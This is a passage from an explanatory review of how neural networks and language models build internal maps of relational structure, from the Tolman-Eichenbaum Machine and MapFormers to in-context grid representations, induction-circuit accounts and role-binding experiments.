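In 2020, James Whittington and colleagues proposed a more specific account, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), named after Tolman and the memory researcher Howard Eichenbaum. TEM is a recurrent network that predicts the next observation on a walk through a graph. The graph can be a room, where the actions are steps north or east, or a family tree, where the actions are "parent" and "sibling".

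TEM keeps two codes. The structural code g represents the current position in the graph, and the sensory code x represents what is there. Each step has four parts:

1. **Move.** The action a selects a matrix that updates the structural code: g(t) = f(W(a) g(t−1)). This is the variant of path integration in which each movement has its own weights.
2. **Predict.** The new structural code serves as a cue to a memory, which returns whatever observation the network stored with that position.
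3. **Bind.** Once the real observation arrives, TEM multiplies every element of g by every element of x. The resulting code p stands for this item at this position.
4. **Store.** TEM strengthens the connections between units that are active together in p, so that part of the pattern can later bring back the rest.

The memory can also retrieve a position from a familiar observation, which lets the network correct errors that have built up in g.

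The network learns at two speeds. Whittington and colleagues trained its weights slowly, over many environments that had the same structure but randomly assigned observations. Memorising that "chair" follows "apple" doesn't help in the next environment, where the observations are reassigned, so only the rules of the structure are worth storing in the weights. The memory starts empty in each environment and fills as the network explores.

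Here is a made-up family:

```
              Ana
           /       \
        Bea         Cy
       /   \       /   \
     Dot   Eli   Fay   Gus
```

The top position is T, the two below it are L and R, and the bottom four are LL, LR, RL and RR. In this example, the network has already learned the rules from other families and starts at LL, where its input is "Dot".

| Relation | New position | Name there | How the network knows it |
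|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | LL | Dot | Sees it |
| parent | L | Bea | Sees it |
| sibling | R | Cy | Sees it |
| sibling | L | Bea | Predicts it |
| first child | LL | Dot | Predicts it |
| aunt or uncle | R | Cy | Predicts it |

The network has not seen the last three links in this family before. It never learned that Cy is Dot's uncle, but it has learned from other families that "aunt or uncle" leads from LL to R, and its memory holds "Cy" at R.

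The retrieval is easy to write out if we simplify the memory so that it stores each name directly with its position. After the first three rows, it is

M = x(Dot) g(LL)ᵀ + x(Bea) g(L)ᵀ + x(Cy) g(R)ᵀ.

If the position codes have length one and are perpendicular to one another, M g(R) = x(Cy), because the other two terms are zero. The network can use structure to infer a missing link between people it has stored, but it cannot infer a missing person. For example, it could not retrieve Fay, because it has stored nothing at RL.

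Whittington and colleagues found the same pattern in the trained model. In a new environment, its accuracy rose with the share of places it had visited, not the share of links it had travelled. A system that memorised links one at a time would show the opposite.

On spatial graphs, some structural units developed periodic maps that resembled grid cells, and some of the bound units resembled place cells. When the observations changed, the bound units fired in new locations while the structural units kept their relations to one another. Place cells and grid cells behave much the same way when a rat enters a different room.

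TEM learns the structural code and how each relation changes it. Its designers supplied the rest: separate codes for structure and content, multiplication to bind them, a fast memory, and labels for the relation being followed. They also divided the structural code into modules before training, so TEM doesn't explain why brains have grid modules. The separation of structure from content is also an assumption, though the model's success shows how useful it is.

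### The transformer version

In 2022, Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed that TEM's memory is closely related to the attention in a transformer. In the simplified memory above, cueing with the current position g(t) gives

M g(t) = Σᵢ xᵢ (gᵢ · g(t)).

Each stored observation xᵢ counts in proportion to how closely its position matches the current one. Attention computes

output(t) = Σᵢ vᵢ softmaxᵢ(kᵢ · q(t) / √d),

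where q(t) is the query from the current token, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of an earlier token, and d is their number of dimensions. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Apart from the softmax and the scaling, the two formulas are the same.

| TEM | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Structural code at the current position | Query |
| Structural codes at earlier positions | Keys |
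| Earlier observations | Values |
| Rule that updates the structural code | Rule that assigns position codes |

With TEM's full bound codes, the match between two memories is (xᵢ · x(t)) (gᵢ · g(t)), so an item counts only if both its content and its position fit the cue.

An ordinary transformer's position code gives a token's place in the text. To make a transformer behave like TEM, the researchers instead gave each token a position in the graph, updated by a learned matrix for each action. They also restricted the queries and keys to position codes, and the values to observations. The resulting network developed grid-like position codes and learned much more efficiently than TEM.

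The algebra shows only that a transformer's attention can perform TEM's memory retrieval. The code is a map because the model also updates a position in the graph, and the researchers added that mechanism themselves. The algebra doesn't show that an ordinary transformer will learn it.

### MapFormers

*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) describes two practical problems with TEM and its transformer version. Both models need a list of the possible actions in advance, and both multiply matrices one step at a time, which is too slow for training on long texts. A MapFormer is a transformer that learns from the data which tokens are actions and can update all its positions in parallel.

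It does so with rotations. Rotating by an angle α and then by β is the same as rotating once by α + β, so a sequence of moves reduces to a sum. For each token, the network computes a movement Δ from the token's vector. The position code after t tokens is then a rotation by the angle

θ(t) = ω (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ),

where ω is a learned speed. The network has many such rotations at different speeds, like grid modules with different spacings. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common way to encode position in transformers, is the special case in which every token moves the code by the same fixed amount.

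Suppose a MapFormer reads a walk along a corridor. These are the values it should learn:

| Token | right | apple | right | chair | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement Δ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Position on the map | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

After "left", the network is back at position 1, so attention retrieves "apple" and predicts it. Counting back a fixed number of tokens would not work, because "apple" is three tokens back here but would be seven back if the walker had gone one step further before turning round.

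The first "right" is also at position 1, but it doesn't interfere. In a network trained on a two-dimensional grid, Rambaud and colleagues found that action tokens had values close to zero and so added almost nothing to the output. Objects had movements close to zero, and opposite actions had opposite movements. The network learned this without labels for which tokens were actions and which were objects.

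Rambaud and colleagues trained small networks on walks over a grid 64 cells wide and tested them on new walks. The object at each location was random, so they scored predictions only at places the walk had already visited. One version of MapFormer keeps position codes separate from content, as TEM does, and they call it a model of episodic memory. The other version, which they call a model of working memory, rotates the queries and keys themselves.

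| Network | Walks like those in training | Shorter walks, smaller grid | Longer walks, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapFormer, episodic, one layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MapFormer, working memory, one layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The same, limited to one dimension of movement | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| RoPE transformer, one layer | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| RoPE transformer, four layers | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

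The third row is the most informative because its network differs from the one in the row above only in how many dimensions of movement it can represent. It solved a one-dimensional version of the task perfectly but failed on the grid, which is strong evidence that the full network relies on a two-dimensional map.

MapFormers also learned to continue sequences of nested brackets. After training on sequences of 32 tokens nested up to four deep, a single layer predicted valid continuations for sequences four times as long, and for others nested eight levels deeper. Opening and closing a bracket moved the position code in opposite directions, and each type of bracket had its own dimension. Rambaud and colleagues describe this as storing a stack in the position code. But the position after "[ (" is the same as after "( [", so the code counts the open brackets of each type without recording their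 order. Attention presumably has to recover which bracket was opened last.

Family trees are harder because the order of steps matters. A sum gives the same result in any order, which works for steps north and east but not for relatives. From Dot, "parent" then "sibling" leads to Cy, while "sibling" then "parent" leads to Bea. A MapFormer can learn such structures with a richer set of matrices, but it then has to multiply them one at a time, as TEM does. It is an open question whether it could do this in parallel.

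### Clone-structured graphs

TEM and MapFormers assign each item a position that obeys general rules of movement. In 2021, Dileep George and colleagues instead built a model that learns a graph, called a clone-structured causal graph. It is designed for environments in which different places look the same.

Imagine a circular corridor painted red, blue, red and green. Someone walking clockwise who sees red can't tell whether blue or green comes next. The model therefore has several hidden states, called clones, for each observation. Training can assign one clone to the red that follows green and another to the red that follows blue, after which every step is predictable. Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, write the probability of a series of observations x, given the actions a, as a sum over all possible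 paths through the hidden states z:

P(x | a) = Σ P(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) Πₙ P(zₙ | zₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) P(xₙ | zₙ), with n running from 2 to N.

Each clone produces only one observation. The table of transition probabilities, P(zₙ | zₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), is the learned graph. Training alternates between estimating which clones produced the observations and updating the table to fit those estimates.

The model stores structure in a table of transitions and content in a second table that links clones to observations. In a new room with the same layout but different colours, it can keep the first table and relearn only the second, which Swaminathan and colleagues call rebinding. It then represents links in the new room that it has never travelled. In its first room, it has to learn each link separately, because the transition table has a separate entry for each state and action and no general rule that "right" undoes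 "left". But this also means it can represent a wall or one-way door as easily as open floor.

### Clones as an account of in-context learning

The same model can process text if words are the observations and "next word" is the only action. Swaminathan and colleagues use it to explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their account, the model first learns templates, such as a circuit that reverses a list of five letters. A prompt then activates the template that fits it best, and rebinding fills the template's slots with new symbols.

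For instance, a circuit trained to reverse the list A, B, C, D, E may receive a prompt with K, M, N, P, R. The familiar brackets around the list serve as anchors. Between them, the model predicts the old letters with high confidence but receives different ones, so it reassigns only those slots and can then produce the new list in reverse. The same process can give a made-up word such as "dax" the role of "pencil" in a sentence about writing.

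Clones also let the model combine parts of different sentences. If "bread and butter" and "milk and honey" pass through the same clone of "and", the model gives some probability to "bread and honey", even if that phrase does not appear in its training data. "Bank" can have different clones for contexts about rivers and contexts about robbers, which keeps them separate.

One test used an artificial language with five hidden topics that share a vocabulary. With 50 clones per word, the model formed five clusters of states, one per topic. Given passages of eight or ten words, it predicted the most likely next word at least 95 percent of the time. With only ten clones per word, accuracy fell below 75 percent. Swaminathan and colleagues compare this to abilities that appear in language models only above a certain size.

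The model's accuracy on this test followed the same patterns as that of transformers and LSTMs, and like them it failed on topics missing from its training. This makes the account plausible, but it doesn't show that a transformer uses clones. Three very different designs produced similar accuracy, so we can't infer the mechanism in any of them from accuracy alone. Showing how a language model binds names to roles requires experiments on its activations.

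### From designed models to ordinary transformers

All these models are evidence that networks can learn relational structure by predicting what comes next, and that keeping structure separate from content lets them apply that structure to new items. They are much weaker evidence about networks without this built-in separation. The RoPE transformers learned from the same walks and with the same objective as the MapFormers, but none fully solved the task.

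Depth helped the RoPE transformers considerably, possibly because an ordinary transformer needs its early layers to add up the moves before a later layer can use the total to find the right memory. But the four-layer network may also have learned shortcuts, such as recognising when a step reverses the previous one. Its drop from 0.82 to 0.68 on longer walks fits either a shortcut or an imprecise map. Rambaud and colleagues looked for a map inside their own networks, where they knew which weights should contain it. The RoPE transformers were tiny compared with a modern language model, so their failures don't show that larger ones would fail.

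The designed models have less of an advantage on natural text. Rambaud and colleagues trained a 12-layer MapFormer and a matching RoPE transformer on about 100 billion tokens from web pages. The MapFormer's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was 18.79, about 2 percent lower than the RoPE transformer's 19.14. The MapFormer showed no clear advantage on a grammar test, where separating structure from content might have been expected to help. The researchers think syntax may need a different mechanism.

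The designed models suggest what to look for in an ordinary network. If the network has a TEM-like map, the word "right" should change part of its activation by the same rule at every location on the walk. A researcher could fit a matrix for "right" on some starting points and use it to shift the activation at a new one, as in the first section's test on the word grid. If the test failed, the network might still have a graph like the clone model's.

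## Maps that language models build from the prompt

MapFormers learned how grids work from many training walks. An ordinary language model can also learn one particular grid from a single prompt, with no change to its weights, and its activations may come to resemble that grid. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether the model uses this resemblance to make predictions or whether the resemblance is a side effect of copying.

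### A hidden grid of words

The word grid in the first section is modelled on an experiment in *ICLR*, by Core Francisco Park and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over a similar grid of 16 unrelated words. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to neighbours of the current word. Guessing among the 16 words would score about 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average.

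Park and colleagues looked for a map by averaging each word's activations over its occurrences in the last 50 words of the walk, then applying PCA to the 16 averages. The plot showed no grid after a short walk, but after a long one, the averages from layer 26 of 32 formed a slightly warped grid with neighbouring words side by side. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results. In one ring prompt, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruits, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

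The new layout didn't always replace the old one. When the words were weekdays in a shuffled ring, the first two components still showed the normal order of the week, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, given enough examples, the model predicted neighbours from the shuffled ring.

To measure the fit without relying on plots, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

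E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the same sum over all pairs gives a normalised energy. The first section's 16 perpendicular vectors are all equally far apart, so their normalised energy is the 24 links divided by the 120 pairs, or 0.2. A flat, evenly spaced sheet gives 24/640, or about 0.04. The unnormalised energy is zero if all the words have identical activations, so low energy alone doesn't prove there is a map.

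As the walk grew longer, the energy fell to its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task. This timing is weak evidence that the reorganisation caused the improvement, because a longer walk also gives the model more of everything else it could use, such as word pairs to copy. Park and colleagues also proved that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing to a point, their first principal components are the graph's slow waves. For the grid, the measured components matched those waves with a cosine of about 0.95.

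### The argument against memorisation

Park and colleagues did consider copying. A model that simply repeated what had followed a word earlier would always name a valid neighbour, provided that the word had appeared before. If each of l earlier words were an independent draw from n possibilities, the chance of that would be

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

On a grid of 25 words, a model that only copied from the prompt would reach 98 percent accuracy after 100 words if it needed to see a word once, and 91 percent if it needed to see it twice. Llama's accuracy rose much more slowly, gradually for a long stretch and then steeply, so the researchers rejected memorisation as the explanation.

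This comparison rules out a perfect copier, but a poor one that needs many examples of a pair before it copies with much confidence could produce the same slow rise. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses similar reference curves for smaller models, but only to mark when copying becomes possible.

### Induction circuits

In 2026, Arditi proposed a specific copying mechanism in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog track. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation of the word after it. Induction heads attend to a position whose preceding word matches the current one, and retrieve the word there. If "apple bird" appeared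 earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears.

Arditi identified the heads with a separate test. The model read 32 random tokens twice in a row, and each of its 1,024 heads got one score for attending to the previous token and another for attending to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Arditi then set the output of the top-scoring heads to zero during the grid task:

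| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still present |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |

Removing just the top two previous-token heads reduced accuracy to below 0.60. Without the top induction heads, accuracy still rose slowly over the walk, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off.

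The second row is the most informative. Accuracy fell by more than half even though the grid remained in the activations, so the grid alone is not enough to do the task well. The third row is ambiguous because removing the previous-token heads disrupts both the copying and the grid.

### How mixing neighbours produces a map

Arditi's account also explains where the grid comes from. When a previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to an activation, that word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's activation therefore contains its own vector plus a mixture of its neighbours' vectors:

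ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i).

Arditi started with 16 random vectors, which formed a shapeless cloud in a PCA plot. After one round of this mixing, they formed a clear four-by-four grid.

A ring of six words, A to F, shows why. Each word starts with a vector of length one, perpendicular to the others. Mixing adds half of each neighbor's vector, so A becomes A + ½B + ½F and B becomes B + ½A + ½C. The new vectors for A and B both contain some of the original A and B, whereas those for A and its opposite, D, have no components in common.

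| Steps apart on the ring | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before mixing | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Distance after mixing | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.73 |

The distances now increase with separation around the ring, and the normalised energy has halved from 0.4 to 0.2. Mixing multiplies a wave with k cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(2πk/6), which is 1.5 for one cycle, 0.5 for two and 0 for three. The two one-cycle waves accounted for 40 percent of the variance before mixing and 90 percent afterwards, so PCA shows a circle even though no step in the procedure infers a ring.

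The researcher does some of the averaging, not the model. A single activation for "math" carries information about only one earlier word, the one just before it. When Arditi plotted 200 individual activations, those for "math" after "plane" fell between the averages for the two words. Averaging the activations for "math" over all the words that preceded it places "math" among its neighbours.

Arditi concedes several limits. Real heads add a compressed and transformed version of the previous activation rather than a full copy, and the model's many layers transform it further. The analysis also covers only the grid task, where copying is enough. The most serious problem is that mixing alone should produce the grid early, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after a long walk.

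In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Yang, Tanaka and Hu offer a fuller theory that may explain the delay. They assume that attention connects each word to earlier occurrences of itself, to its neighbours, to words in general and to the first token. Over 70 percent of the attention connections they measured were of these four types. In their theory, the activations for each word settle towards a fixed vector as the prompt grows, and each layer then averages those vectors over neighbours again. This repeated averaging strengthens the slow waves. On the ring of six, a second round of averaging would raise the share of the one-cycle waves from 90 to 99 percent.

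The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. The fast waves fade across the layers while the slow ones persist or grow. Yang and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore tolerate errors, and tested this with walks that jumped to a random word 1 percent of the time. After enough context, the model's predictions followed the grid almost perfectly. A model that copied word pairs from the prompt and favoured frequent ones would also tolerate rare errors, so the test doesn't show that the predictions come from the geometry.

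### Moving or removing the map

A map that arises as a by-product may still be useful to later layers, so its origin doesn't settle whether the model uses it. Park and colleagues ran an early test of use that resembles the first section's shift along the sheet. They changed the last word's position along the top principal components to match another word's, and left the rest of the activation alone. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word:

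| Intervention | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 61% | 57% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% |
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |

For the same reasons as with Modell's timeline, this is fairly good evidence that predictions depend on directions the words share. It is less clear that these directions represent position, because late in the network an activation also contains the prediction the model is about to make, and the intervention may partly overwrite that prediction. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the causal relationship incomplete.

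Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism* (2026), removed a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the map. Over ten prompts with the same grid, this reduced accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads left accuracy at 28 percent, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20 percent, close to guessing. Because removing both lowered accuracy more than removing either alone, Ransome argued that the geometry is a significant part of how those heads help with the task, though not all of it.

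The random subspace is a weak control because removing the top principal components also makes the words harder to tell apart. These components are, by definition, the directions along which the word averages differ most, and an induction circuit has to identify the current word before it can find an earlier match. A fairer comparison would remove other directions that distinguish the words just as strongly but don't form a grid.

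Ransome also found good evidence for neighbour mixing. With the same 16 words in the same places, the map occupied nearly the same subspace in every repeat. The subspaces barely aligned when Ransome shuffled the places, as expected if each word's activation depends on which neighbours it has been mixed with.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave the same Llama model prompts that switched between walks on a four-by-four grid and walks on a ring of 16 words. The model needed less context to learn the ring than the grid. They interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, since the ring has 16 links and the grid has 24. But copying could also make the ring easier to learn, because each word on the ring has only two possible successors, so each successor recurs more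 often.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' main geometric evidence comes from prompts in which the grid and the ring used the same words. When a prompt contained equal amounts of both, one pair of principal components showed the grid and a perpendicular pair showed the ring. They argue that an induction circuit would have produced a single blend of the two.

A blend, however, can contain both maps. Suppose that one ring links the weekdays in their usual order and another links every second day, so that its order is Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. If a prompt uses each ring half the time, each day's average activation is its own vector plus a quarter of each of its four neighbours. The wave patterns then have these shares of the variance:

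| Components | What the plot shows | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | The usual week, in order | 61% |
| Third and fourth | The second ring, in order | 31% |
| Fifth and sixth | Neither ring in order | 8% |

One blended set of vectors thus produces two separate maps, which are perpendicular because principal components always are. A grid and a ring of 16 words wouldn't separate this neatly, but if they order the words in unrelated ways, the slow waves of one will be nearly perpendicular to those of the other. Neighbour mixing therefore predicts the two subspaces. The same effect might explain why Park and colleagues found the normal week in the first two components and the shuffled week in the next two.

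The energy measurements don't support the claim either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues predicted that the geometry would come to mirror the graph as the prompt grew, so the energy should have fallen. It rose from 0.785 after 200 tokens to 0.828 after 1,400, with an uncertainty of 0.076. They nevertheless write that the geometry and the behaviour moved together. On their scale, which is normalised differently from the one above, 16 perpendicular vectors on the ring would score about 1.07, one round of full neighbour mixing 0.40 and a perfect circle 0.08. The measured values suggest a weak ring-like layout that was already there after 200 tokens and didn't clearly improve.

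In the first of two interventions, the researchers patched the activation at the end of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. They measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours towards grid neighbours, with 0 meaning no change and 1 a complete switch. The score was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30. The layer 30 score is almost guaranteed to be high, because the model has only 32 layers and the activation already contains most of the finished prediction by then.

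Patching at layer 30 also favoured grid neighbours whose links to the final word never appeared in the ring prompt, which received the patch. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model isn't just replaying pairs it has seen. But the patched activation came from a long grid prompt, where the model could have seen those links and copied them.

In the second intervention, they computed the average difference between activations at the end of grid prompts and ring prompts, and added five times that vector to new ring prompts. This moved the preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector computed from shuffled labels. This is decent evidence that the model has a usable signal for which kind of graph the prompt is based on, though the signal might only reflect something general, such as how many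 different words tend to follow each word. The vector had much less effect on the specific links missing from the ring prompt, where a real map should have helped.

### Links the model has never seen

To test whether a model infers links, researchers need to leave those links out of its prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They again used a four-by-four grid, but each location stood for a group of four words with related meanings, such as animals or foods. At each step, the walk moved to a neighbouring group and added a random word from it to the prompt.

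The setup allows 768 word-to-word transitions (24 links, two directions and 16 word pairs), so in a prompt of 2,048 tokens each occurs fewer than three times on average. The researchers removed certain transitions. For example, "dog" might never come before "bread", even though other animals came before "bread" and "dog" came before other foods. After a long prompt, the model still scored words from neighbouring groups higher than other words on the withheld transitions, though the effect was clearly weaker than for transitions it had seen.

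A circuit that copies only exact pairs can't do this, but one that also matches similar words can. On reading "dog", it could look up what followed "cat". The model would then need to know only which groups are linked, not the overall layout of the grid. Because the words in each group were related, the model had already learned the groups in pretraining. Using unrelated words would show whether it can form the groups from the walk alone, as the clone-structured models in the previous section do when they merge words that play the same role.

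Hosseini and colleagues also found that as the prompt grew, successive activations in the middle layers followed a straighter path, and that straighter paths correlated with better predictions. They made no causal interventions, so they can't say whether the model relies on this straightening.

### Using the map for another task

A model with a map should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Michael Lepori and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* and concluded that models make little other use of their maps.

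In the paper's first experiment, four open models (three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B) had to name a valid next word. The models did well when the walk was the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. When the same walk was in the user's message, accuracy dropped sharply, although the activations matched the graph at least as well. The copying account fits this result. In the second format, markers separate the last word of the walk from the model's answer, so an induction head at the final marker attends to what followed earlier markers, not to what followed earlier occurrences of the last word.

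In the second experiment, the prompt contained a walk on the grid followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in such a pair never appear next to each other in the walk, so the models couldn't answer by copying a word that came right after the new word in the walk. On the four-by-four grid, they got about 40 percent right.

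Even that score may overstate how well the models used the map. On this grid, the two-step rule has only eight valid pairs, and the prompt gave six of them. Those pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a 13th, so a model that guesses among the three remaining words will be right a third of the time. When Lepori and colleagues gave every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75 percent, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle.

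They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly. All four models date from 2025, so current models may do much better.

Calling these maps "inert" now looks too strong. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, rule and answers, with the words in different places. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, even when the examples used a different kind of graph.

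Adding examples to the prompt did not make the map of the final grid any clearer. Probes recovered the links between words equally well with no examples and with 32, and the Dirichlet energy barely changed. But the examples changed which directions in the activations encoded the map, and a probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the map, repeatedly retraining the probe to find any that remained. This reduced the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random directions did, and the gap was wider when the prompt included examples.

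This is the best evidence so far that a model can apply a map it built from a walk to a different task, though it uses the map only partly. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates. Their control shows that erasing arbitrary directions doesn't have the same effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect from erasing other information relevant to the task.

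### When the prompt states the order

David and Fomin's findings seem to contradict the weekday result in *ICLR*. In their prompt, they defined a new order for the days and stated that the normal one didn't apply. In Gemma-31B, the RSA score was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the normal week. When they defined a family tree instead of a cycle, the same seven days separated by their depth in the tree.

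The two groups measured activations at different tokens, which explains much of the contradiction. Park and colleagues averaged activations at the weekday tokens, while David and Fomin used the last token of the question, just before the answer. When David and Fomin looked at the weekday token, they also found the normal week, and the new order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence. Model size also matters. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the original experiment, scored only 0.08 for the declared order, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the normal week.

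The studies also differ in how the prompt conveys the structure and whether copying could produce the answer:

| Study | Structure in the prompt | Required output | Could copying suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Walk or linked pairs | Any neighbour of the last word | Yes |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues | Walks on two graphs | Any neighbour of the last word | Yes |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Walk over groups of words | A word from a neighbouring group | Only by matching similar words |
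| Lepori and colleagues, two-step rule | Walk plus examples of a rule | The word two steps away | No, but elimination helps |
| David and Fomin | Order stated outright | The item one or more steps later | For one step |

David and Fomin used patching to test whether the models rely on these representations. In a question about one day, they replaced that day's activation with another day's. Gemma-31B then always answered with the day after the replacement in whichever order applied, new or normal. The patch worked under both orders in all the larger models, but in the smaller ones it worked only in early layers or under only one order.

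This shows that the answer depends on the patched day and on the order in the prompt. But as with "piano" in the first section, replacing a whole activation doesn't show that the model uses the ring, because it could instead be looking up the next day in the stated list. David and Fomin acknowledge that they haven't identified which direction in the activations has the effect.

The behavioural results suggest that Gemma-31B answers by following the links stated in the prompt one by one. When it had to answer immediately, it was always right about the next day in the new order of the days, but its accuracy averaged only 57 percent over questions of one to six steps. With the normal week, it stayed near perfect at every distance. When the prompt made it work through the new order one step at a time, it reached 100 percent. If the model answered by rotating around the new ring, four steps should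 be about as easy as one. Following links one by one would produce the errors it made.

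## How language models store and combine stated relations

David and Fomin could not determine from patching whether Gemma-31B used a ring of days or a list of links. Qin and colleagues designed experiments that can distinguish the two, using relations stated in plain sentences such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They found that language models mostly store the individual links and combine them when a question requires it, rather than assigning each person a position in a shared coordinate system as the names appear.

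### Three names and two links

The study covers 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with between 600 million and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relations among three items and then asked a question. The 14 settings came from four families:

- family trees
- orderings, such as who is older or which place is further north
- signed interactions, such as genes that activate or repress one another
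- equivalences, such as variables that are equal or unequal

The models had to answer immediately, in one word and without worked examples. Most models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relations the prompt didn't state, such as that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They could still do this when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so the ability doesn't depend on what they had learned about particular names.

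### Moving Eve into Beth's place

When a model reads the question, all its information about the family comes from the activations it computed for the two sentences. These activations form a table in which each row holds one token's activations at every layer. In a mosaic experiment, the researchers record the tables for several prompts and assemble a new table from their parts. They hold the new table fixed while the model reads a question and answers it. Unlike a probe, a mosaic experiment detects only information that affects the answer.

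The first experiment tested how a model attaches a relation to a name. The model might tag "Beth" with the attribute "has mother Alice", or it might represent the family as a set of roles without names and bind each name to a role. To compare these hypotheses, Qin and colleagues recorded a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona.", and replaced the row for the first "Beth" with the row for the first "Eve". Eve's mother should still be Daisy if the row carries a tag, but should be Alice if the row carries a name bound to a role, because Eve would take over Beth's role.

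Gemma-3-27B answered "Alice" and gave almost no extra probability to "Daisy". It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the sentence about Carol still contained Beth's original row. The researchers attribute this to both rows for "Beth" containing the same label for the person in the middle, so that any name with the label inherits all of that person's links. When asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, which fits this explanation because both names now had the middle label.

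A simple record of word order can't explain these answers, because the altered table would then amount to "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which leaves Eve without a daughter. In two further tests, the answers hardly changed when the researchers exchanged the position information attached to "Alice" and "Beth", once by swapping their rows and once by using rows computed at each other's positions in the text.

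These tests don't rule out a simpler reading. Every prompt introduced the three people in the order of the chain, so the middle person was always mentioned second. The label might therefore mean only "person 2", with the links between numbered people stored separately. It would still be a nameless symbol, as Qin and colleagues propose, but not a location on a map. Prompts that state the second link first could help distinguish the two readings.

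### Adding a name to a role

The next experiment tested how the model combines a name with a role. The simplest possibility is addition. If a(n, s) is the row for name n in role s, then

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s).

The difference between the same name in two roles is then

a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_role(s₂) − φ_role(s₁),

which doesn't depend on the name. Qin and colleagues call this difference a role-swap vector. If the formula holds, they can measure the vector on one person and apply it to others.

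In a made-up example with two numbers per row, the name parts are (5, 0) for Alice, (0, 5) for Carol and (3, 3) for Daisy. The first role adds (1, 0) and the third role adds (0, 2).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Daisy in the third role, minus Daisy in the first | (3, 5) − (4, 3) = (−1, 2) |
| Alice in the first role, plus the difference | (6, 0) + (−1, 2) = (5, 2), Alice in the third role |
| Carol in the third role, minus the difference | (0, 7) − (−1, 2) = (1, 5), Carol in the first role |

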